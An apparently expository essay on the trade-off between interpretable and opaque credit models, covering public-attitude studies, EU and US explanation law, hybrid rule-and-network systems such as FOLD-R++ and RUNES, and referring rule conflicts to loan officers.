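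This is evidence against the assumption that officers will correct more errors when they can read the model, but it doesn't refute it. Everyone saw a list of the features that mattered most overall, so even the opaque models came with some explanation. Each person predicted only one output per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important feature. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test whether people could catch a wrong prediction. Someone can understand the lender's list well enough to predict that it will refuse the nurse, and still wrongly believe that she will default.

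### What members of the public prefer

People say explanations matter to them, but many give them up for a more accurate system. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In representative American and British samples, people rated the importance of explainable AI at about 3.7 out of 5. They rated it higher when the stakes were high or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. The ratings fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

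In two further studies, people moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In the larger study, with 1,344 people, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small.

Lenders don't face choices as extreme as the slider's endpoints. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains its decisions, so it is unsurprising that people avoided it. Someone who favours accuracy on this slider might still prefer a readable model that is right 88% of the time to an opaque one that is right 93% of the time. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

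A readable rule can fail to satisfy the people it affects. When a hospital put administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The public gets little from a simple rule if the organisation using it can describe it as too complex to explain.

People who have time to hear evidence seem to distinguish between uses of AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members of the public. The jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing four possible uses of AI. For each use, they chose between an expert system that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, a random forest that matched human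 experts and gave partial explanations, and a deep learning system that beat human experts but gave no explanation.

| Votes from 36 jurors | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

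In the medical cases, jurors wanted the system that would save the most lives. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations because these could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. Nobody asked the jurors about loans, but a rejected loan applicant, like a rejected job applicant, can use the reason to do better next time.

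Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the two juries disagreed about which system to use for recruitment. Manchester's jurors split their votes equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the one with partial explanations. The organisers had also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems. The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine would have little bearing on a case like pneumonia, where a readable model was as accurate as the best opaque ones.

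Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, found a similar difference between medicine and other uses. They asked 468 people online to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. The systems were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate, and the more accurate ones were less transparent. People favoured accuracy more for diagnosing eye disease than for hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. Describing the systems by their error rates instead of their accuracy did not change which one people chose, but it did affect how much they trusted it.

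Hunsicker and colleagues also told some people that they would have to justify their choice. The researchers decided not to interpret the result of this instruction because 106 people later answered a question about it incorrectly.

The most transparent system in this experiment made five times as many errors as the most accurate one. A lender choosing between models with error rates of 12% and 7% faces a much smaller difference, and good additive models often narrow it further. Participants also had no budget, regulator or customers to consider. Their answers suggest what the public might accept from an organisation, but the pneumonia researchers' decision is better evidence of how practitioners weigh real risks.

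### What the law requires

US law requires a lender that refuses a loan to state the factors it actually used, whichever model it chooses and whether or not the prediction is right. The lender would not comply if it cited a rule fitted to an opaque model that had in fact used other factors.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right to an explanation in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force. Van der Veer and colleagues noted in 2021 that legislators had removed this right from the binding articles. But those articles do entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation.

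In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or a national court, which would decide how much she could see.

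A lender can meet this standard without an interpretable model. It can run an opaque model on altered versions of the nurse's application to see how different data would change the result, then tell her that it would have accepted her if she had asked to borrow a third of her salary. With the rule list, it can read the same answer from Rule 2. The ruling, like the US duty, concerns whether the explanation describes the procedure. The explanation is partly meant to let people contest the decision, so it may help correct a wrong one, but the nurse would still have to show that the lender was wrong about her.

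Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. As Hunsicker and colleagues note, the Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements apply to the system as a whole, so a system that is right 93% of the time could meet them and still be wrong about the nurse.

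Ramachandram and colleagues point out that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or specify how to test one. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and found that only a minority explicitly connected their methods to policy or risk controls. They recommend recording which rules applied in each case and which version of the model produced the result. Such records would help a court reconstruct the nurse's refusal, but the court would also need evidence about her to find out whether it was a mistake.

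### Rules for some cases and a stronger model for the rest

A lender does not have to use the same kind of model for everyone. It could use rules where they are reliable and an opaque model elsewhere. If the rules decide a share c of cases with accuracy a₁, and the other model decides the rest with accuracy a₂, the overall accuracy is

c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₂.

Suppose a lender's rules cover 60% of applicants and are right about 95% of them, while the opaque model is right about 93% of all applicants. The rules probably cover the easy cases, so a₂, the opaque model's accuracy on the other applicants, is probably below 93%. If the opaque model is right about 96% of the applicants covered by the rules, a₂ is 88.5%. The combination is then right in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.885 = 92.4% of cases. The lender gives up 0.6 percentage points of accuracy so that 60% of applicants get a decision from a rule they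 can read.

The other 40% get either no rule or one fitted to the opaque model's output, which has all the problems of fitted rules. These are also the harder cases, where more decisions are wrong and applicants have more reason to want an explanation. The lender should tell applicants which kind of explanation they are getting, since the two may look identical.

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, divided the work the opposite way. An opaque model made the prediction when its confidence was above 0.6; otherwise, the prediction came from rules. The rules were produced by FOLD-R++, a program that learns general rules and then exceptions to them. For example, one rule classified a breast tumour as malignant if its cells were not uniform in size, unless one of three exceptions applied.

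They tried this with four kinds of model on five medical datasets, for a total of 20 combinations. The rules significantly improved accuracy in six and significantly reduced it in two. The largest gains were for support vector machines, a type of classifier that did badly on some of these datasets. On a protein dataset, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 87.5%, but the rules alone scored 95.2%, so the developer would have done better to use the rules alone. The two significant losses were for random forests, which were already at least 96% accurate. In those cases, the rules sometimes overrode correct predictions that had low confidence.

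Handing a case to the rules helps only if they are more accurate than the model on the cases where it is unsure. A developer who first chose the most accurate of the four models for each dataset would have gained almost nothing from the rules. For those models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.15.

This design can also pair a prediction with an explanation that supports a different label. For one breast cancer patient, a neural network correctly predicted "malignant" with almost complete confidence, while the rules implied "benign". The system kept the network's answer, but its only explanation came from the rules and supported "benign". Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge this limitation.

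Another of their examples is puzzling for a similar reason. The system changed a patient's label from no heart disease to heart disease. By their account, the patient met the conditions of the rule for no heart disease, and the exceptions did not apply. Taken literally, that explanation supports the label the system had just rejected. An exception they do not print may have applied, but a doctor reading the explanation could not tell.

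### Rules with a network that corrects them

A third design uses rules in every case and lets a neural network adjust their conclusions. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) describes one such system, RUNES, which predicts the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. One of its rules might be that if a customer bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago, the next purchase is likely to be a motherboard or a power supply.

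The system works in four steps:

1. It finds every rule whose conditions are met.
2. Each of these rules gives a score to every possible next event, and the system adds up the scores.
3. A neural network looks at the same sequence and adds its own correction to each total.
4. The system converts the corrected totals to probabilities and predicts the most likely event.

Suppose the rules give a motherboard a score of 2.0 and a monitor 1.0. The network subtracts 0.5 from the motherboard's score and adds 1.2 to the monitor's. The totals are then 1.5 and 2.2, so the system predicts a monitor. The user can see the rule about computer cases, which still supports a motherboard, and the size of the network's correction, but not the reason for it.

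Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained the rules first and then froze them so that the network could not take over their work. They used five datasets to test the rules alone, the full system, and an ordinary transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models).

| Dataset | Number of rules | Accuracy of rules alone | Accuracy of RUNES | Accuracy of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
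| Holidays | 26 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Bach chorales | 33 | 21.0% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Software commits | 51 | 19.6% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| Rolling mill | 77 | 34.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Amazon purchases | 42 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

RUNES performed nearly as well as the transformer on most of these datasets, but on three of them it relied heavily on its network. On Amazon purchases, no rule applied to 83% of the test cases. For those cases, users would see only a default prediction from the rule part and the network's correction to it.

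The short lists of rules are still a considerable achievement. Bauerschmidt and colleagues also counted the rules in XGBoost, treating each path through one of its trees as a rule. For Amazon purchases, XGBoost had more than five million rules and was less accurate than RUNES. Nobody could read them all, even though each has an if-then form.

The network in RUNES has the same role as the loan officers in the reviewer formula. Excluding the software commits, at least one rule applied in 64% of test cases on average, and the rules were right in 43% of those cases. The network corrected a wrong answer in 17% of them and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3%. It thus corrected about 30% of the rules' errors (17 out of 57) and reversed about 7% of their right answers (3 out of 43), which reduced the error rate from 57% to 43%.

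On software commits, the corrections lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The rules were already close to the transformer in accuracy there, so the network could improve little on them. A developer can detect this by comparing the rules and the network on data held out from training, and then use the rules alone.

The size of a network's correction to a rule-based prediction can help users decide whether to accept it. On the rolling mill data, corrections that shifted the probabilities a lot rarely replaced a right prediction with a wrong one, but small shifts that changed the prediction were often mistakes. Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest keeping the rules' prediction when the shift is small, although this loses some accuracy.

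They also suggest trusting the rules when the rules and the network agree. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two, but agreement is not strong evidence that the label is right. When a rule applied, the rules alone and the full system were both right in 40% of cases and both wrong in another 40%. If the two always gave the same wrong label when both were wrong, their shared predictions would be right only half the time. Whether the label was right or wrong, the user would see a rule, a label that follows from it, and a network that had left the label unchanged.

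### Leaving conflicts to a person

A lender with unordered rules could also decline to decide automatically when the rules conflict. Suppose the nurse owns her flat, and Rule 2 and the earlier rule about homeowners give her opposite labels. The software would send her application to a loan officer with both rules attached, instead of picking the rule with the better record and hiding the other.

Suppose rules conflict for 80 of 1,000 applicants, and the software's usual way of breaking ties is right for 48 of them. The software is also right for 832 of the other 920, so its overall accuracy is 88%. If officers decide the 80 conflicting cases instead, accuracy rises to 89.2% if they get 60 right, but falls to 87.2% if they get only 40 right.

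The lender should include the officers' decisions when it reports its accuracy. Otherwise it could leave out the 80 conflicts and report that its rules are right 90.4% of the time, without making any more correct decisions.

Abstaining changes the explanation more than the accuracy. The officer sees that the lender's rules conflict and which fact supports each one. This gives the officer a specific question to investigate, whereas the usual notice gives only reasons to refuse. The lender could also give the nurse a more honest explanation by telling her that owning a home counted in her favour.

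Reviewing these conflicts takes officers' time. Conflicts may be rare if the lender has a handful of rules, but a large rule set can contain thousands of pairs that could conflict. If half of all applications matched conflicting rules, officers would have to decide half of the loans. The lender could send them only the conflicts between rules with similar precision, and otherwise follow the more precise rule, such as one that is right 95% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time.

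The software also cannot detect a conflict when only one rule applies. If the nurse rents her home, only Rule 2 applies, so the lender refuses her automatically, with the same simple explanation as before.
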